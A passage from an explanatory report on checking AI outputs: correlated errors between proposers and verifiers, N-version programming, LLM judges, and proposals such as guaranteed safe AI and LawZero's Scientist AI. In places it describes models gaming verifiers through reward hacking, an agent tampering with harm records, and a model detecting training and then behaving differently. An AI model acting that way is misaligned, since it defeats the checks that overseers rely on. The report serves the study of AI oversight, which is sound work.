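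Another remedy is to stop generating candidates before the results get worse. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the number of candidates, N, grows. A developer can then look for the best N using examples of known quality. The software can also pick an answer at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance, so that one extreme score has less influence.

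Choosing the highest-scoring answer works better on some benchmarks than on others. Using a score that combined several verifiers, Iyengar compared this method with choosing among the answers that a language model judge had accepted. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the answer chosen from those the judge accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were about 43% and 46% to 49%. How well the method works depends on whether right answers receive the very highest scores, which a verifier's average accuracy doesn't measure.

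The danger is greater when developers use the verifier's scores to train the proposer, because the proposer can learn to produce answers that the verifier overrates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on medical and science questions raised their scores partly by exploiting the verifier's errors. The gap between these scores and the judgments of a stronger reference panel was clearest with the weaker of two verifiers.

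### One company's model reviewing another's draft

Microsoft's Researcher agent writes reports based on web pages and a user's work files. In March 2026, Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* described a new feature called Critique, in which OpenAI's GPT drafts the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before the user receives it.

Microsoft says the review improves the report's structure and completeness, favours reputable sources and ensures that citations support the key statements, so Claude helps revise the draft as well as judge it. Microsoft mentions no threshold for rejecting a report and no fallback, so Critique seems closer to an editor than to a binding check.

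There is little published evidence on how much the review adds. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft as saying that Researcher now scores 13.8% higher on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. But TestingCatalog (2026) reports that the comparison is with a Perplexity system that uses Claude Opus 4.6. To measure the review's effect, Microsoft would have to compare the same GPT drafts before and after Claude's changes and count the errors Claude removed, missed and introduced.

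Critique was initially the default when Researcher chose the models automatically. According to Microsoft's current instructions, users select it from a menu. Only members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, can use it. In August, Microsoft (2026) still listed Critique as in development on its product roadmap.

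## Shared errors: when both models are wrong in the same way

A checker may catch planted errors more reliably than the proposer's real mistakes, partly because cases that mislead the proposer may also mislead the checker. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs safer by writing each one several times.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. The computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority result. Some systems had only two versions, including one in the Gothenburg area, where Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This resembles a proposer and a checker with a safe fallback, and it has the same weakness. If both programs wrongly give a green light, their results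 match and the signal stays green.

Analyses of multi-version programming assumed that separately written versions of a program fail independently. If so, and if two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, both would fail on only one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment designed to test this assumption.

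Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program had to read simulated radar data, work out which of 15 conditions held, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson, who ran the experiment, told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

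Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs. At least four programs failed on 361 of those, and eight failed on two of them.

The failures of some pairs overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so by chance the two would probably never have failed together.

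The shared faults came from similar misunderstandings. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which can be done by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these faults. When they asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

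### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the task was too small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers had worked too casually. In their view, a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six versions had very few identical faults.

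In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults isn't enough to test it, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They also noted that their own programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments.

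The best answer to the critics was a larger experiment led by NASA, which one of them, John Kelly, had worked on. Four universities produced 20 programs, using a process similar to UCLA's, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs again did not fail independently.

Both sides could agree that extra versions helped. In the original experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. The benefit also varied a lot. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

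N-version programming was expensive because each version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again.

### Why working separately isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

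P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely, so the two programs will almost always fail together more often than the first term alone implies.

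Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, yet both land tails in 26% of throws rather than 25%.

The difference is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 5.8 inputs per 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.03 inputs per 1,000. In the example they both fail on 3.7, because nearly all the failures occur on a few inputs that most programs get wrong. A low error rate is therefore not evidence that errors are independent.

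For the same reason, adding more versions helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote among five programs reduces failures by a factor of about 100. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. When more than half of all programs would fail on a particular input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. A panel of language models has the same problem with questions that most models get wrong.

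Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to programs developed by different methods. For example, one team might use a different programming language or a different way of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

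The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In theory, deliberately different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The statistical model doesn't identify which methods would achieve this.

### Counting the errors that get through

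The same formula applies to a proposer and a checker. For each case x, let p(x) be the probability that the proposer is wrong, and c(x) the probability that the checker passes a wrong proposal for that case. Then

rate of wrong releases = (average of p) × (average of c) + covariance of p and c

Take 1,000 invented cases, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
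| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Proposer's error rate | 2% | 60% | 7.8% |
| Wrong proposals | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Share the checker passes | 5% | 80% | 63% |
| Wrong releases | 0.9 | 48 | 48.9 |

Now suppose a developer tests the checker by planting one error in each of the 1,000 cases. The checker passes 45 errors in easy cases and 80 in hard cases, so its measured pass rate is 12.5%. The developer multiplies this by the proposer's error rate of 7.8% and expects about 10 wrong releases per 1,000. The actual number is about 49, and the covariance accounts for the other 39.

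Both measurements were accurate, but the planted errors were spread evenly over all cases, while 60 of the proposer's 78 real errors were in the hard cases, where the checker is also weak. The developer believes the checker catches seven errors in eight, but it catches only 37% of the proposer's real errors.

The average pass rate can also lead a developer to choose the wrong improvement. The table compares four checkers for the same proposer.

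| Checker | Passes errors in easy cases | Passes errors in hard cases | Average pass rate | Wrong releases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 80% | 12.5% | 49 |
| Improved on easy cases | 1% | 80% | 8.9% | 48 |
| Improved on hard cases | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 37 |
| Strong where the proposer is weak | 13.3% | 5% | 12.5% | 5 |

The checker with the lowest average pass rate prevents almost no additional harm. The last checker has the same average as the original but releases only a ninth as many wrong proposals, because its covariance with the proposer is negative. Littlewood and Miller described this possibility.

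Planted errors can also make c(x) itself look too low. A checker may be more likely to accept one wrong answer to a question than another, and the wrong answer the proposer tends to give may be the same one the checker would have given.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a set of 12,032 questions with more options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

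Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will be counted as making the same mistake. But a checker that chooses the same plausible wrong option as the proposer will still miss the error.

The 60% agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors that a checker would miss. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts the proposal if the answers match. If it is wrong on 70% of the questions that the proposer gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the proposer on 60% of those, it will accept 42% of the wrong proposals. The 70% is invented, and the real figure would have to be measured for each pair of models.

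Kim and colleagues tested a model as a checker by using its answers to grade other models. It overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers that differed from its own.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. The researchers' regression for the Helm questions implies that when two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time.

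*Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the paper's measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions even if they never get the same question wrong. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give to all the options, not just their final choices.

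### Accepting one's own errors

A checker may use the same model as the proposer. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six fairly small models that answered questions about medical images. Each model later judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

That could simply mean that the models accept almost anything, so Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model wrote them. They used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to spot. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors. Their odds of acceptance, meaning the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. A judge that accepts half of other models'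 errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

A common remedy is to hide the proposed answer, so that it can't influence the checker, and have the checker answer the question afresh. Jin and colleagues tried this on questions about images that a model had already answered wrongly. In 79% of cases, the same model repeated its answer or gave one compatible with it. This happened mainly because the model misread the image again, not because the original answer influenced it.

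Such errors also persist through repeated revision. In another test, a model had five rounds to improve its answers using its own feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and the checker had approved them. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

These results may be worse than those for other tasks. The models were small, and Jin and colleagues found that false accepts were 22 to 34 percentage points more common on medical images than on general ones.

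### How many checks is a panel worth?

If one checker misses too much, a developer might add more. The benefit depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent checks:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of verdicts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Eight verdicts count as eight if ρ is 0, but only as one if ρ is 1.

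*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) applied this formula to automatic grading of mathematics. A small Qwen model answered each of about 25,000 problems eight times, and software graded each answer by comparing it with the known solution. The correlation between grading errors on the same problem was 0.53, so eight verdicts carried as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. With this correlation, even a thousand verdicts would carry less information than 1.9 independent ones.

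The 1.7 comes from one grader judging eight answers, so it doesn't measure the value of a panel of different checkers. Xin also notes that the correlation may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. As evidence on panels, Xin cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine language models acting as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Suppose we add a second checker to the invented example above, with the same pass rates as the first, and require a proposal to pass both. Even if the two checkers err independently within each group of cases, the number of wrong releases falls only from 49 to 38 per 1,000, whereas multiplying the average rates would predict about one. The second checker catches most of the errors the first one missed in the easy cases, but passes 80% of those the first one missed in the hard cases.

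### What can reduce the overlap

It is easy to choose a checker from another company, as Microsoft's Critique feature does. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, but only modestly. On the Helm questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. On the larger set of models, the difference was about 7 points for pairs from the same company and 8 for pairs with the same basic architecture. Models from different companies can still make almost the same errors. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

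Checking with a different model at least avoids the extra leniency that Jin and colleagues found in models judging their own errors. But the different model has to be good at the task. In the agent experiments described earlier, Qwen became safer when another company's model made the predictions, but less so than when Qwen checked itself.

Training the world model on different data should help if the proposer's mistakes come from gaps or biases in its own data. Patient records that wrongly make a treatment look harmful will mislead any model that learns from them, whoever built it. However, there is little direct evidence of how much different data helps. Models from different companies differ in many ways besides their data, so comparisons like Kim and colleagues' can't isolate its effect. Separate sources can also contain the same misconception. The students in Virginia and California had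 different teachers and experience, but in an early analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities.

**Other inputs.** A checker can use information that the proposer doesn't have. Aircraft, for example, have instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles, so a fault in one is less likely to affect the others. Even small differences between inputs can help. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software in slightly different states. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only under very specific conditions. Another experiment reran the missile-defence programs on slightly altered inputs after a failure. The program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault.

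With language models, the extra information also has to affect the verdict. Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one. The checkers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones, so the correct image did little to help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Asking a more specific question worked better. The software compared the proposed answer with an alternative, identified a visible difference between them, and asked the model about that detail without showing it either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the checker had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the correct ones. By the paper's counts, more than half of the answers that remained accepted were wrong.

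**Executable checks.** Software that runs a calculation or a test doesn't misread a question the way a language model does. In a 1985 experiment cited by Littlewood and colleagues, a system tested each result of a program and switched to a second version if the test failed. This prevented about 70% of the failures that the first version would have caused alone.

But a person or model has to write the test, and may misunderstand the problem in the same way as the proposer. A programmer who forgets that points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees will probably not test for that case. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together.

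The grading software can also fail consistently on certain kinds of answers. In Xin's experiment, grading errors were strongly correlated (0.69) for answers containing square roots, but uncorrelated for answers with units written after the number. If a grader rejects correct answers because they contain a square root, asking for seven more answers in the same form won't help.

Developers can measure the overlap to learn how much protection the checker gives, though measuring it doesn't reduce it. In the invented example, a sample of 1,000 ordinary cases would contain about 78 wrong proposals, and the checker would pass about 49 of them. That is easily enough to show that the pass rate isn't 12.5%. Finding the 78 errors is harder, because someone has to establish the right answers without relying on either model. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend testing each pair of proposer and judge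 against known answers.

Measurement becomes impractical when errors must be very rare. To be 99% confident that a system fails in no more than one case in 1,000, a developer needs about 4,600 cases in a row without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues. For one in 10,000, the developer needs about 46,000. Aviation rules for critical systems imply a limit of about one failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at that level.

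### A world model built from the proposer's own base

If a developer fine-tunes a world model from the same base model as the proposer, both models start with the same knowledge and errors. Suppose the proposer recommends clicking "Save" on a website to store a private draft, but the button publishes the page. A world model with the same base will probably also predict a private draft, and the gate will release the action.

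Fine-tuning can correct this if the training records include someone pressing that button and the page going public. It can't correct mistakes about actions missing from the records, where the world model has to rely on what it learned as a base model. The proposer is also most likely to need a check on those actions. A test on common actions would miss the problem, because the records cover them well.

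The results for medical images and multiple-choice questions support this concern. A model that answered a question again without seeing its earlier answer usually repeated its mistake, and models with the same architecture shared more errors than models with different ones. But these experiments didn't involve world models, and the models in the medical study had no new records to learn from between answering and checking. The tests in simulated households and shops showed that such records can greatly improve a small model's predictions.

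A developer could measure the effect of a shared base by fine-tuning two world models on the same records, one from the proposer's base and one from another base. If both predict ordinary transitions equally well, the developer can give them the proposer's real mistakes and compare how many each approves. If the world model with the proposer's base approves many more, it shares a weakness with the proposer that its accuracy on ordinary transitions didn't reveal. If both approve most of the mistakes, changing the base won't be enough, and the checker needs records or measurements that cover the cases the proposer gets wrong.

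## Proposals for a checker with its own account of the world

Several research proposals aim to reduce shared errors by giving the checker an account of the world that people can inspect, or one learned differently from the proposer's. They are more ambitious than the systems described so far and much less tested.

### A proof that software can check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a checker with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which may be a proof that, according to the world model, the system always meets the specification, or a proven upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

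Suppose a language model recommends how much water to add to a 100-litre tank each minute. According to the world model, the valve adds at most 6 litres a minute when open and nothing when shut. Ordinary software reads the level every minute and keeps the valve shut whenever the level is above 80 litres. The specification requires that the level never exceed 90 litres.

The proof takes two steps. If the tank holds 80 litres or less, the level can rise to at most 86 in the next minute. Above 80 litres, the valve is shut, so the level can't rise. A tank that starts at 80 litres or less will therefore never exceed 86, whatever sequence of recommendations the language model makes. Tests could cover only some of those sequences.

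A proof is easy to check even when it is very hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, and the proposer can remain a black box.

The certificate doesn't prove that the world model is right. If the shut valve leaks a litre a minute and nobody draws any water, the level will rise from 86 to 91 in five minutes. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the valve doesn't behave as the model assumes.

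Developers can allow for some error in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to estimate ε from real outcomes.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold in each case, so that nobody has to predict the person's choice. But such a proof could never guarantee getting the last seat on a cheap flight, because another buyer might take it first.

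Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. SafePred, the checker for computer-use agents, would rank low on all three because it uses a language model to predict consequences, interprets rules written in ordinary language, and offers no quantitative guarantee.

### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a checker of this kind in its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks posed by other AI agents.

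ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose AI had advanced so quickly that better tools for it would achieve more than specialized AI systems. The agency cancelled the programme's machine-learning work, including a phase planned for 2026 and 2027, and moved £18 million to the tools. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

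The programme now funds a common language for mathematical models, a database that can require a valid proof before it stores a theorem, and ways for people to review what AI systems produce. Human review matters because people still have to judge whether the specification and assumptions are right, even though software can check the proofs.

The first application is cybersecurity, where an adequate world model is easier to write because it may need to describe only a program's permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Writing the proofs for such software has always taken a lot of skilled work, which AI might reduce.

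Ammann's plan describes goals and funding, not results. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its tools could later help someone build a gatekeeper, but they don't yet show that one would work for medical advice or web agents.

### Scientist AI: predicting without goals

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a checker that estimates probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the design, called Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail.

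The Predictor, the central part of Scientist AI, learns to estimate whether statements are true. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it can pick up the errors and aims of the people who wrote that text. Suppose 100 websites claim that a supplement cures migraine. The Predictor's training data record that each site made the claim, with "the supplement cures migraine" as a separate statement that may be true or false. The Predictor then weighs possible explanations for the claims: the supplement may work, the sites may have copied one another, or they may be selling it.

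The training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so Bengio and colleagues argue that it gives the Predictor no incentive to influence people. By contrast, a chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them.

When another AI system proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm with the action and without it. The gate compares the two on a log-odds scale:

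excess risk = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the chance of harm if the system releases the action, and p₀ is the chance of harm if the action is withheld. The gate blocks the action if the excess risk is above a threshold, α. The table uses invented probabilities and sets α to 1.

| Chance of harm if released | Chance of harm if withheld | Excess risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
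| 5% | 1% | 1.65 | Block |
| 45% | 40% | 0.20 | Release |

The second action adds more risk in percentage points, but the gate releases it because the situation is already dangerous. This comparison suits cases like the chemical plant, where doing nothing often leads to a shutdown. Passing the gate doesn't make the second action a good choice, and a person might know a safer one.

Scientist AI may share fewer errors with a language model because it learns to explain claims instead of repeating them. But Bengio and colleagues say it could use the same data and network architecture as an ordinary language model. If the data leave out how ill the patients were, its Predictor can consider how ill they might have been, but it can't recover the missing information.

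### Judging an action by the worst plausible explanation

A checker that considers several explanations needs a rule for combining them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied a cautious rule that uses whichever still-plausible explanation predicts the highest risk of harm.

In the earlier example, an agent proposes changing the version of Python on a computer. The checker has three explanations of how the computer is set up. Bayes' rule gives each a posterior probability, which depends on how likely it seemed at first (its prior probability) and how well it predicted the evidence. These numbers are invented.

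| Explanation | Posterior probability | Chance that the change breaks an important service | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other program uses the old version | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| A minor script uses it | 24% | 5% | 1.2% |
| The package manager uses it | 6% | 60% | 3.6% |

The products add up to an average risk of 5.5%. If the limit is 10%, a gate that uses the average will release the change.

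The cautious rule ranks the explanations from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the running total up to and including it. This α is a cut-off for plausibility, not the risk threshold in the previous section. The running totals here are 70%, 94% and 100%, so the third explanation has a probability of 6%. With α at 0.05, it needs at least 5%, so the rule keeps it, and the gate blocks the change because that explanation gives a 60% risk. With α at 0.1, it needs at least 10%, so the rule drops it. The highest remaining risk is then 5%, and the gate releases the change.

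More evidence can settle whether the gate should release the change. Suppose the agent scans the computer and finds no program that uses the old version. If the chance of this result is 100% under the first explanation, 50% under the second and 10% under the third, the posterior probabilities become about 85%, 15% and 0.7%. The rule now drops the third explanation even with α at 0.05, and the gate releases the change.

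Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for this rule. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × prior probability of the true explanation

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk among the explanations that the rule keeps. This holds for every action at every step. If the true explanation had a prior probability of 20% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.01. With α at 0.05, the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 75%.

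The proof assumes that the true explanation is on the list, that it had a prior probability above zero, and that the software calculates the posterior probabilities exactly. If a nightly backup uses the old Python version and none of the three explanations includes this, the guarantee doesn't apply. Each explanation must also give a probability of harm, so someone has to define harm or provide data about it. The observations don't have to be independent of one another, which is useful because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

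Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simple simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards. It sought high rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game.

With α close to 0, the rule blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game started with 1,024 equally likely explanations, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about 0.00005, which would make the rule extremely cautious.

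The experiment also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. With a limit of 10%, explosions were common even when the gate used the true risks. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well. With a low enough α, the cautious rule is likely to keep both explanations. If tampering counts as harm under either one, the gate can block the first attempt.

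### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero's main result is mathematical. Bengio and colleagues consider all the Predictors that training might produce, and call one dangerous if it would cause too much harm even behind the gate. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both quantities should be small, but they don't measure them in a trained system.

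The argument covers harms that would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, such as a long series of false safety judgements that hide one plan. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. This is a serious limitation for a verification layer, because most of the failures described so far were of this kind. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or prompt injection.

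Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. In separate experiments, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activations of existing language models at one sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence perfectly. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently afterwards.

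An outside study tested for consistency, a property that Scientist AI is supposed to have. In the Python example, the model's answers about the three explanations imply an overall risk of 5.5%, so a consistent model should also give 5.5% when queried directly. If the model gives 2% instead, a gate with a 3% limit will release or block the same action depending on how the software queries the model.

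*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent language models for this kind of inconsistency. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth. A checker could use the gap as a warning sign, much as UNISafe uses disagreement between networks, though a consistent model can still be wrong. None of the models came from LawZero, so the results don't show whether its training method would improve consistency.

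### LeCun's architecture: limits inside the planner

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* puts the safety check inside the planner. The system proposes a sequence of actions, a learned world model predicts the results, and a cost module assigns them a cost. The planner changes the sequence to lower the cost, carries out the first action and plans again. Some costs are built in and can't change during training, so a developer could use them to penalize harm.

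A verification layer accepts or rejects a finished proposal. LeCun's design instead uses predicted harm to help shape the proposal from the start, which could save many rounds of rejection and revision. However, like other systems that search with a world model, it tends to select actions whose harm the model underestimates, and a separate checker that uses the same model would miss that harm too.

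Whether a cost term acts as a limit depends on how the developer sets it. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup in 10 seconds without risk, or in 4 seconds with a 10% chance of breaking a glass. If the cost is the time in seconds plus 50 times the chance of breakage, the fast plan has a cost of 9 and the safe plan has a cost of 10, so the robot takes the risk to save six seconds. With a weight of 100, the fast plan's cost rises to 14 and the robot chooses the safe one. A strict limit would exclude every plan with more than, say, a 5% chance of breakage, and the system would need a fallback when no plan qualifies.

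Researchers have since demonstrated the planning part. In 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple grasping and placing tasks for robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. The planner chose actions whose predicted result was closest to an image of the goal, so the experiment didn't test cost functions as safety limits. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, hasn't announced such a test. The latent safety filters described earlier provide more direct evidence on learned limits, although they check actions from a separate controller.

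### Objections and replies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a useful proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them visible. They add that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough model must be possible. This second reply is less convincing, because an AI system needs only one harmful plan to work, while a checker has to predict the effects of every plan it might receive.

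**Defining harm.** Harm is hard to define because the same chatbot advice may help one person and hurt another, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but an AI system that optimizes for the substitute may satisfy it without preventing the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrow requirements, such as proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. For broader requirements, AI systems could look for cases where two definitions of harm lead to different results, and people could decide which is right. The researchers also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a definition of harm, which is true but doesn't make one easier to write.

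**Calculating the probabilities.** Three hundred unknown yes-or-no facts have more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can go through them all. Both papers by Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the probabilities. In Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer generates a few relevant explanations, and the Predictor averages over them.

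This works better for an average than for the cautious rule, which requires finding a rare but alarming explanation. If the software draws ten explanations at random according to their probabilities, it has a 54% chance of missing one with a probability of 6%. With 50 draws, that chance falls to about 5%, but the chance of missing an explanation with a probability of 1% is about 61%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding the plausible explanations is much harder than estimating the probabilities alone, and suggest training a network to search for the cautious ones.

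**Learned approximations.** A network that estimates the risk can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, like the checkers it is meant to improve on. Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and withholding an answer when uncertainty is high. They also argue that overconfident errors should become rare among the questions the system normally receives if training brings the Predictor close enough to the true posterior probabilities.

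But as with answer verifiers, repeated attempts make it more likely that one of these rare errors lets a harmful proposal through. The 2024 paper leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit such errors. Bengio has said that the checker must be at least as smart as the agent, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A more capable checker should make fewer errors, but as the results on shared errors showed, more capable models can make mistakes that are more alike.

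*AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. For the Python change, the software could make a copy of the computer, install the new version there and test whether the package manager still works. That test could reveal the problem even if the Predictor did not account for it.
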